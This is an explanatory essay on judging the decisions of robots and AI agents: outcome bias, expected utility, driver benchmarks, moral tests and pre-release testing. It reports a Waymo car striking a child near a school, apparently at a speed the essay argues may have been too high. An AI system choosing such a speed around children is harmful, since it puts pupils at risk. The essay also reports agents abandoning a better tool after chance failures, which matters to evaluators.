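# How to tell whether robots and AI systems make good decisions

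## What makes a decision good, and why one result cannot show it

An autonomous system is a robot or AI program that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars are the most familiar example. Others include hospital delivery robots and AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by calling software tools, editing files and sending messages. Without that approval, somebody has to judge from outside whether the system chooses well. Looking at the results is the natural way to do this, and it can work over a long run of similar decisions. It mostly doesn't work for a single decision, because nearly every result depends partly on chance.

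Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who coined the term "decision analysis", defined a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources, and O'Reilly's *Introduction to Decision Analysis* starts from that definition. Under this definition, a delivery robot that has computed six possible paths has not yet made a decision. It makes one when it turns into a corridor, because it then uses battery charge and time that it can't get back. Waiting at the junction also uses time, so that is a decision too. An AI agent makes a decision when it sends an email or deletes a file, but drafting a plan it can still drop hardly counts as one.

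Engineers usually split decision-making into three stages: perceiving, reasoning and selecting. The system first turns camera images, sensor readings or text into an estimate of its situation. It then works out what each available action would probably lead to, and commits to one. The whole rule that takes it from situation to action is its policy, whether programmers wrote the rule or the system learned it from data. In many learned systems, one neural network does all of this at once, and the stages are only a convenient description, but they still help an evaluator find where a fault lies.

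### Decision quality

INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a memoir of Ron Howard by four colleagues, describes how decision analysis began. At a seminar for General Electric, a participant asked Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. He said "of course" and spent that night wondering how. Nobody can store nuclear waste a hundred times and count the successes, so any judgment of such a decision at the time has to rest on something other than its result. Howard said in an interview for Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’* that "you can't rate the quality of the decision from the quality of the outcome".

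What the analyst looks at instead is the decision-maker's information and preferences, which Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, set out to represent explicitly. Decision quality, then, is how good a choice was given the aims, the options and the information available when the system (or person) made it. The usual way to make this exact is expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | I) × U(a, s)

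Here a is an action, s is a way the world might be, I is the information available at the moment of choice, P(s | I) is the probability of s given that information, and U(a, s) is a number for how desirable the result of a would be if s were the case. The sum runs over every possible s. A good decision is an action that has, or ties for, the highest expected utility. The result that later occurs counts in the formula only as one of the possible results, weighted by how probable it was given I.

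Expected utility is one of several standards for judging decisions. Another ranks each action by its expected utility under the least favourable of a set of probability estimates, which suits a decision-maker who distrusts any single estimate. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses expected utility as a stated standard on the ground that decision theorists share it more widely than any other, without claiming that it is the only correct one. That approach seems right for evaluators too, as long as they name their standard before grading any system by it.

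### A blood sample and two routes

Suppose a hospital robot can carry blood samples to the laboratory through a service corridor or through the public lobby. Samples arrive in usable condition 90% of the time through the corridor and 70% of the time through the lobby. If a usable sample counts as 1 and an unusable one as 0, the corridor has an expected utility of 0.9 and the lobby 0.7, so a robot that has these figures and picks the lobby makes a bad decision.

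Which route is better depends on the utilities as well as the probabilities. If the corridor is slower and the delay reduces a sample's value to the doctors by more than about 22%, the corridor's expected utility falls below 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 0.70, and the less reliable route becomes the better choice. For the rest of the example, we assume that the delay doesn't matter.

Good and bad decisions can each meet with good and bad outcomes, which makes four combinations:

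| | Sample arrives | Sample is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the corridor | Good decision, good outcome (90% of corridor trips) | Good decision, bad outcome (10%) |
| Robot takes the lobby | Bad decision, good outcome (70% of lobby trips) | Bad decision, bad outcome (30%) |

The mixed cells are familiar from ordinary life. Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* gives the examples of someone who applies for a job they really want and doesn't get it, and someone who drives uninsured for a year without an accident. What the table adds is how common the mixed cells can be. If the robot makes 100 trips by each route, it loses about 40 samples, and 10 of those losses follow the right choice. It delivers about 160, and 70 of those deliveries follow the wrong one. A hospital that investigates only its losses will never look at 70 of the 100 bad decisions. (With AI agents, evaluators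 meet the same thing as the "lucky pass".)

An engineer who doesn't know the percentages might try each route once. The corridor succeeds and the lobby fails with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. The reverse, which favours the worse route, has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. In the remaining 66% of cases, both trips succeed or both fail, and the engineer learns nothing about which route is better. Even after five trips on each route, the lobby is ahead about 10% of the time and the routes are tied about 24% of the time. The lobby is ahead more often than after one trip because there are fewer ties.

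How many trips would be enough? A common convention asks for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. That means the test should raise a false alarm in only 5% of trials when the routes are in fact equal, and should detect the real difference in 80% of trials when it is there. The standard approximation for the number of trips per route is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 59

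where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. So the engineer needs about 60 trips by each route. At that number the corridor will deliver around 54 samples and the lobby around 42, and the test needs a lead of roughly nine to rule out chance at the chosen level. Even then it misses the difference one time in five. And this is a large difference, between two fixed routes, with a result that anyone can read off at the laboratory door.

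### When a result is evidence, and when it is bias

A single result can still be evidence about a decision. Suppose a reviewer learns that a sample was lost but doesn't know which route the robot took, and had considered both routes equally likely. Trips through the lobby fail three times as often as trips through the corridor, so the loss raises the probability that the robot took the lobby from 50% to 75%. The reviewer is right to suspect a bad decision. If the log then shows that the robot took the corridor, the suspicion should disappear, because the loss was evidence only about the route.

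Baron and Hershey (1988) argue in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that an outcome may tell a judge something about what the decision-maker knew. If the judge already has all the information the decision-maker had, the outcome adds nothing about how well the decision was made, and rating the decision higher or lower because of it is outcome bias. To test for this bias, researchers therefore need to give people all the relevant information and vary only the result.

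In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated decisions in 15 medical cases, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician went ahead with the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Every student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their first rating, which if anything narrowed the gap.

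People may suspect that a doctor knew more than the story mentions. Baron and Hershey therefore also used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know, and a wider rating scale, from −30 to 30. A man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the sure $200 instead, his average rating was 15.1 when the bet would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

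The last of the five experiments comes closest to an evaluator's job, because it asked 111 students whether they would let another student go on choosing for them. The other student drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then from an ordinary deck, and a red card won $20 for both students. The first card gave some evidence about the mystery deck's mix, so switching decks was a better decision after a loss than after a win. But the raters favored the student who won. After two wins, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

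Outcome bias is often accompanied by a different error, hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how probable it would have looked beforehand. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the robot should have seen the loss coming, while one with outcome bias may accept that the risk was 10% and still mark the robot down. Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities in their stories to isolate outcome bias, but outside the laboratory the effects of the two biases can add up.

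The original study had only twenty students, but a much larger one has since found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass story to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The replication used only that story, and like the original it had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it doesn't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

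### Luck in the lessons that AI agents write

AI agents increasingly review their own decisions. After a run, the agent writes a short lesson into a memory file and reads it before the next run. If the run failed through bad luck, the agent may write a lesson against a sound choice and avoid that choice in later runs.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of one link in that chain, using 256 synthetic worlds. Each world was a routine office or computing task with two interchangeable tools. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter assigned either a success or a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A fresh session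 of the same model then received the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first.

The new session could read the log, so the lesson gave it no additional evidence, but the lesson still made a difference. After a chance failure of the better tool, the 11 models named the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when they had the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect. Nakayashiki suggests, but did not test, that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, they tell the model to reflect on why the run failed, which assumes that something was wrong with the run.

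Models varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own failure lesson. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it in the conditions used for the main comparison, and in one lesson Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Asking the lesson's writer to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome cut the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needs to change, cut it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model, and nobody yet knows whether they would also stop an agent from learning that a tool has really broken.

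This is a single-author preprint that no outside human reviewer has assessed. The models only named a tool in an artificial setting, so the study doesn't show how often working agents make this error. However, Nakayashiki published the protocol before the main run and released the records afterwards. The study seems solid enough as evidence that the error can occur in machines without a human reviewer to introduce it.

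### Where the distinction comes under strain

Patients don't care how well the robot reasoned. They care whether the blood arrives, and it can look perverse to praise a decision that lost it. National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) grants that judging by outcome comes naturally, as when a company judges a hiring decision by how the new employee performs. The public seems to agree. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked after their first experiment said that outcomes should not count, but in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues only 44 of 705 people leaned that way. (Those 44 still gave higher ratings after a success, 1.71 against 0.96.)

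But expected utility already depends on outcomes, and in this example on nothing else. It assigns a value to the sample's arrival and weights that value by its probability. A hospital that wants more samples to arrive should keep its robot in the corridor, even on the morning after a sample is lost there. The objection does show that people do more after an accident than grade the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that heavier punishment for worse consequences can make sense, partly because it is usually hard to find out what the person knew, and the severity of the harm is some evidence of negligence. A hospital might also owe a patient compensation for a loss that followed a good decision.

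It is harder to judge a system that chose well on the information it had but should have gathered more. Suppose every corridor failure comes from a jammed door, and the robot could check the door's status with the building's computer before setting off. A robot that checks takes the corridor on the 90% of trips when the door works and the lobby, where 70% of samples arrive, on the other 10%. This raises its success rate from 90% to 97%. If checking takes almost no time or energy, failing to check is itself a bad decision, even on trips when the door works. The definition covers this case because gathering information counts as another option with its own expected utility.

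More checking is not always better. In another of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would catch 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the probability only to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), about 17%, so the test can't change the treatment decision and only adds cost and danger. The 41 participants nevertheless rated the physician who ordered it at 11.2 or 16.8, depending on whether cancer later appeared, and the one who skipped it at −9.3 or −1.0. Evaluators will make the same error with machines if they reward them for appearing diligent.

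A lasting objection to the formula is that people can disagree about what I includes, meaning what the system could have known. The robot's camera may have recorded the jammed door while its perception software discarded the image. The warning may have been stored in memory that the robot didn't search, or the answer may have needed ten seconds of computing when the robot had two. Choosing the corridor can be sound given the estimate that reached the selecting stage and unsound given what the cameras recorded. Both verdicts can be right, since the first judges one component and the second judges the whole machine. A third might judge the engineers who released it. The evaluator has to say which of these is being judged, and should do so before looking at the result.

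Sometimes the evidence can be read in two ways. In half of Nakayashiki's worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Dropping the better tool after one failure is plainly an error there, and the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the effect was about 18 points. An agent in that half could take a recent failure as a sign of a current fault, so Nakayashiki calls its switch a deviation from the log rather than an error. Most of the headline effect therefore comes from worlds where the switch may not have been an error.

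Studying a robot's choices does not always show whether it decides well, either. Helzner models a decision-maker that is more likely to pick an option the higher its expected utility, with a parameter α setting how sensitive it is to expected utility. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the decision-maker comes closer to always maximising expected utility. For the two routes, an α of 10 would mean taking the corridor about 88% of the time. In simulations where the options' probabilities depended on the decision-maker's own beliefs, Helzner could recover α well but learned little about the beliefs and utilities behind the choices. A robot that keeps taking the lobby may have wrong figures for the routes or may put a high value on speed, and its choices alone may not show which. A robot can also be consistent without deciding well, because it can perfectly maximise expected utility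 as it calculates it while using absurd figures for both routes.

### When many outcomes are enough

Outcomes reveal decision quality under the right conditions, and the blood-sample trial illustrates most of them. The trips have to be comparable, which they aren't if the robot takes the lobby only when the corridor is crowded. They also have to be reasonably independent, because 60 trips in a week with one broken lift are closer to a single observation than to 60. The score has to count what people want from the delivery. Helzner adds that treating outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality assumes the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. That assumption is reasonable in some controlled settings and doubtful in many others.

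The test also needs enough trips, and the number required grows quickly as the difference between the routes shrinks. Telling a 90% route from an 88% route with the same test takes about 3,800 trips on each instead of 60. Evaluators usually report such results with a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the result is given the number of trips.

A long record shows how good a policy is, or here a route, but individual trips can still be better or worse than the average suggests. The record also changes what we can expect the robot to know. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. You learn something from each card if you don't know the mix, but nothing if you already know the deck and replace the card each time. A robot that took the lobby on its first day, with no figures for either route, made no mistake. The same choice after 60 trips by each route,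 with the counts in its memory, is a bad decision, even on the seven trips in ten when the sample arrives.

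## Choosing the standard: compared with whom, and by whose values

The blood-sample example gave the probabilities and utilities, so anyone could calculate the better route. A driverless car on an ordinary street doesn't come with these numbers, and nobody has agreed how many seconds of a passenger's time justify a one-in-a-million risk to a pedestrian. Instead of calculating the best decision, evaluators therefore usually ask whether the car did as well as a driver, rule or group of people they accept as a standard.

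Whether we judge a decision to be good can depend on the standard we choose. Suppose a driverless car passes a school at 20 mph during morning drop-off, where the limit is 25 mph and most people drive at 27. The car is within the law and slower than the average driver. But a careful driver who noticed the children might slow to 12 mph, a better route planner might avoid the street until nine o'clock, and the parents might want no driverless cars there.

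### What to compare with

The average human driver is the natural standard for judging whether driverless cars make the roads safer, because ordinary drivers are the ones the cars replace. In the RAND Corporation's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) argued that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths than allowing cars only slightly safer than the average driver, in nearly all the futures they modelled. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a sober, attentive driver who switched to a car only as safe as the average driver would take on extra risk. The standard is also better suited to judging crash rates over whole fleets than single decisions.

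An attentive and competent human is a stricter standard, and closer to what courts already expect of individuals. A driver who hits somebody while texting can't excuse it by proving that many other drivers text too. This standard is hard to apply because someone has to say what an attentive and competent person would have done, and the evaluator can rarely find one who was in the same place at the same moment.

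A panel of experts can judge decisions that have no obvious human equivalent and can consider circumstances that a rule leaves out, but experts show outcome bias too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to review cases in which patients had come to harm, and varied only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points. A panel should therefore rate a decision before it learns the result.

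The most demanding standard compares the system's decision with the best choice open to it, given its sensors, its computing time and what it could find out. A driverless car can look in every direction at once, so it seems odd to excuse it for a crash just because a human would have crashed too. But this standard is the expected-utility standard again, and it needs the same probabilities and values that nobody has supplied. It also invites hindsight bias, because after a crash it is easy to think of something better the car could have done.

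Legal rules are easier to check. A car that passes a school bus with flashing red lights has broken the law whether or not a child was crossing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes an inquiry into this behaviour in 2,895 cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether a software fix failed, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. But legality is a poor guide to whether a decision is good. Driving at 25 mph past a crowd of children may be a bad decision even where it is lawful, and a car may be right to cross a solid line illegally to give a cyclist room.

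The people affected may want something that no traffic law requires. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin have asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off. Pupils bear some of the risk without having chosen it, which is a good reason to take the request seriously. But the passengers who would lose their rides are also affected, and a school district can't speak for them.

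### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, against which officials will assess vehicles before authorising them. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The phrase "careful and competent" closely follows existing criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The government preferred this standard to that of the average driver, which takes in people who drive drunk or tired.

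The Act gives no reaction times or following distances. A court can decide case by case what a careful driver would have done, but engineers who run thousands of simulated tests need numbers. They also need to treat "careful" and "competent" as separate requirements. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as timely awareness of risk and "competent" as driving skill, which is clearest in critical situations. It adds that an overly careful driver is a poor reference, because a car built to match that driver would be too slow to be useful.

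United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. Testers can run either one through a simulated conflict to check whether a good human driver could have prevented the crash. In the simpler model, the driver ignores a neighbouring car that is cutting in until it has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to reach the brake, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. In the other model, which has no sharp thresholds, the driver brakes gently for a slight risk and harder as the risk grows.

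In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. In each one, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the record and let each model take over. The simpler model generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other braked much earlier than the humans, and the researchers judged it overly careful. Leaving out events in which the human crashed makes the comparison a little unfair to the models, but only 3 of the initial 685 events were crashes, so including them would probably have changed little.

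One regulation therefore describes two very different drivers in the same way. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead proposes learning the benchmark driver from large-scale recordings of human driving, partly because rule-based models can handle only one to three other road users. This would make the benchmark more realistic, but it would also copy the recorded drivers' habits, including how fast they drive near schools, unless someone first selected the careful drivers.

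### A driver who never looks away

Waymo calls its benchmark driver NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses NIEON as a pass mark before letting cars drive with nobody behind the wheel.

Each test begins with a conflict that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light. Analysts mark the moment when the surprising behaviour begins and a later moment by which the danger has become plain. The gap between them is the ramp-up time, and the modelled driver's response time is a straight-line function of it:

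response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The values of a and b come from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. A pedestrian who leaps out produces a short ramp-up and a quick response, while a car that drifts slowly across a lane produces a later response. The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome. A real driver has to pick one, so the benchmark is somewhat harder to beat.

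Waymo can also make the benchmark stricter by lowering a, which is roughly like comparing the car with a quicker human. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. To pass, the car must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious-injury events, within each group of similar scenarios and across the two broad classes of road user. It doesn't have to do so in every scenario. A collision with a child counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian.

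This is a far higher standard than the average driver. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human meets it, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. They also cite reconstructions of fatal crashes in which replacing the person who had to react with the modelled driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk.

Still, the comparison starts only when someone else does something surprising. The car already has a speed and a position by then, and the model has no rule for choosing either, so in the survey's terms it tests competence much more than care. Waymo uses this test alongside several others, so the gap need not be a fault in its whole programme. It is a fault when somebody uses the model to judge a crash in which the car's earlier speed or position may have been poorly chosen.

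### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and headed north. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. She reported minor injuries.

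Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, that is a real advantage, equivalent to braking about 0.3 seconds sooner, assuming the car and the human both brake at 7 metres per second squared.

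NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, asks instead whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. Waymo's statement gives no approach speed for its modelled human driver, but the phrase "this same situation" only makes sense if that driver also arrives at about 17 mph. The model takes the approach speed as given, so it can't show whether 17 mph was too fast.

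Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of how much that leaves out. Under constant braking,

(impact speed)² = (approach speed)² − K

where K depends on how hard the car brakes and over what distance. For the Waymo car, K is at least 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point, and just as hard, would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph. For the modelled human, who brakes later, K is 17² − 14² = 93, and the corresponding speed is about 9.6 mph. So a person with ordinary human reactions who had slowed to 9 mph because of the queue would have stopped in time, while the car with quicker reactions hit her. The published speeds are approximate and the girl was moving too, so nobody should lean on the decimals.

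Whether 17 mph was a bad decision depends on the information available as the car came round the corner. The crash alone can't settle it, for the reasons that applied to the lost blood sample. It was drop-off time at a school, with other children and a crossing guard in the area, and a child might get out of any car in the queue. Driving 200 feet at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about six seconds longer, and the car had no passenger to delay. A lower speed looks better on those facts, although an estimate of how often children run out from such queues would make the case much stronger.

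The speed limit doesn't resolve the question. The NTSB places the crash in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That may be true, but the car was pulling away after a turn and could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph in the second or so after it left the slower zone. The agencies also describe the scene differently. NHTSA says the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. A line of waiting cars outside a school is arguably a clearer warning than a double-parked SUV that a child may get out.

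Neither agency has announced a final finding. In early September 2026 the NTSB had not determined a probable cause, and The Straits Times mentions NHTSA's investigation without reporting a result. NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, and has asked it to explain any decision-making that led to a collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank.

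### Choices on which people disagree

Hardly anyone objects to slowing down for children, but people who agree on all the facts still disagree about other choices. A benchmark driver is little help with those, because careful and competent drivers would disagree too.

The best-known attempt to find out what the public wants is an online game called the Moral Machine. A driverless car can't stop, and the player chooses which of two groups will die. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on about 40 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk, which let the researchers estimate each one's effect separately. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players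 spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

Awad and colleagues thought that regulators should at least know when a policy would offend the public, but they didn't propose to program cars by majority vote. Their survey is useful for anticipating public objections, but it is a much weaker standard for judging a car's decisions. The participants were volunteers, included a disproportionate number of young, educated men, and had to choose between two groups. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) also let people say that a car should treat the groups equally, and most chose that option for features such as age and sex.

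Even a perfect sample wouldn't settle whether the majority is right. The players tended to spare people of higher social status, and few people would defend a car that did the same. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out choosing between victims based on personal features such as age or sex. Someone who trusts the survey more than the commission needs to explain why popularity should matter so much here. One reason is respect for the people who will live with the cars, but that doesn't obviously justify letting a majority decide whose life counts for less.

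Players of the game also have certainty that a real car lacks, because they know who is in the road, how old everyone is, and who will die. The important choice for the car in Santa Monica was how fast to drive before it was clear whether anyone would run out, and it never faced a choice between victims.

### From passing as human to grading the reasoning

Another approach is to ask whether a machine's moral judgments could pass for a person's. Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000), in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, discussed a moral version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge talks about morality with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. They noticed that a machine could fail this test by being too good. In an alternative version, the judge compares what each did and picks the less moral one. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more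 often than the human. They worried that this standard might still be too low, because people often behave badly.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the Moral Turing Test*, reject the test because a machine can deceive the judge or produce acceptable answers from poor reasoning, and because matching a human may fall short of what the machine can do. They want verification instead, in which designers build a reasoning process that outsiders can inspect and use to predict the system's behaviour. This seems right for a hospital robot, since staff need to know in advance what it will do. But the moral disagreement remains, because someone still has to specify which behaviour the inspectors should look for. Today's large neural networks are also very hard to inspect in this way.

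How well an AI system does can depend heavily on the version of the test. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of moral explanations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Without knowing the source, the participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. When told that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance, possibly because its explanation seemed better. GPT-4 therefore did well in the comparison but failed to pass as a person. Neither result shows whether it would act well, because the participants were judging written explanations.

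Newer tests assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios in which an AI system either advises a person or decides for itself. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, such as identifying who could be harmed, weighing the trade-offs and making practical recommendations. Two models can recommend opposite actions and both score well, which suits dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. Another 150 examples test whether a model can reason within a named ethical theory, such as Kant's or Bentham's. Chiu and colleagues found that scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well a model reasoned about moral questions.

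MoReBench in effect lets a computer apply a panel of experts' opinions thousands of times. It inherits the experts' blind spots, and a model may learn to mention every consideration on their list without giving any of them weight. (Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the decision is a separate problem.) *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need tests that can distinguish producing morally appropriate answers from producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A familiar dilemma is a bad test of this, since the model's training data may have included both the question and a respectable answer.

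### Whether people hold robots to the same norms

Comparing a robot with a good human assumes that both should act the same way, which people don't always believe. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked 316 people online about a runaway train carrying four miners. A human or a robot could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one miner but save the four. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. They generally thought it permissible for a human to divert the train, yet they blamed humans more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

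An evaluator who used human behaviour as the standard here would be asking the robot to do something that many people would blame it for. But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked participants about a human drone pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone that had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which put a child at risk, and cancelling the strike, which risked a terrorist attack. Only 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI system, and only 51% about the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norm to all three, and more than 80% said that the decision-maker should launch.

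Participants still blamed humans and machines differently. Malle and colleagues suggest that participants saw the pilot as part of a military chain of command, which can justify a pilot's choice in ways that people don't readily apply to a machine. Both studies used invented stories and online participants, so they are weak evidence about how a family would judge the self-driving car that hit their child. But they give evaluators a practical reason to ask people first what the decision-maker should have done, then reveal whether it was a human or a machine, and ask separately how much they blame it.

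## Testing decisions before the system is released

Once evaluators have chosen a standard, they have to find out whether the system meets it, preferably before it can hurt anyone. Testers can check every decision of a system as simple as an anti-lock brake, which compares a few sensor readings with fixed thresholds, by putting it in every situation it could face. They can't do this for a driverless car or an AI agent, so they have to choose which situations to try, and they can only occasionally prove something about the rest.

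### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose we describe a driverless car's approach to a school by 20 features, such as its speed, the light, the rain, the gap between two parked cars and the height of a child standing behind them. If each feature can take only five values, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator that ran 1,000 combinations a second would need about 3,000 years to finish, and one more feature would raise that to about 15,000 years. Each combination is also only a starting position. If the child can then do one of three things at each of ten moments, every starting position leads to 59,049 possible sequences of events.

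An autonomous system can face too many possible situations for testers to try them all, a problem engineers call the state-space explosion. Opinion pollsters solve a similar problem with a random sample, but testers can only draw a representative sample if they know how often each situation occurs. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US Department of Defense, argues that nobody is likely to know this for autonomous systems.

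A wrong guess about how often a condition occurs can make the predicted failure rate far too low. If a delivery robot fails on 10% of icy trips and 0.01% of all others, testers who assume that one trip in 1,000 is icy will predict an overall failure rate of about 0.02%. If one trip in 20 is actually icy, the real rate is about 0.51%, roughly 25 times the prediction, even though the testers correctly measured how the robot performs on ice.

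Even a perfect sample has to be very large when failures are rare. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. At 30 mph, a million hours is 30 million miles. A car with that fatality rate would have about a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident. Testers would need about 90 million miles without one to be 95% confident that the car was no worse than that. The researchers add that any change to the car's planning software means the testing must start over. That seems too strict for a small fix in an isolated part of the code, but retraining a neural network can change its decisions in almost any situation.

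Missing a situation in testing is also more serious with machines than with people. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. A misjudgment of a junction in a car's software affects the whole fleet, rather than a single car as it would with a human driver.

### From operating conditions to simulated scenarios

Testers usually begin by writing down the conditions in which the system may operate. For a driverless car, engineers call this the operational design domain. It might cover certain streets, speeds up to 45 mph and any weather except snow and ice. This reduces the range of situations to test, provided that the car can detect when it is about to leave those conditions.

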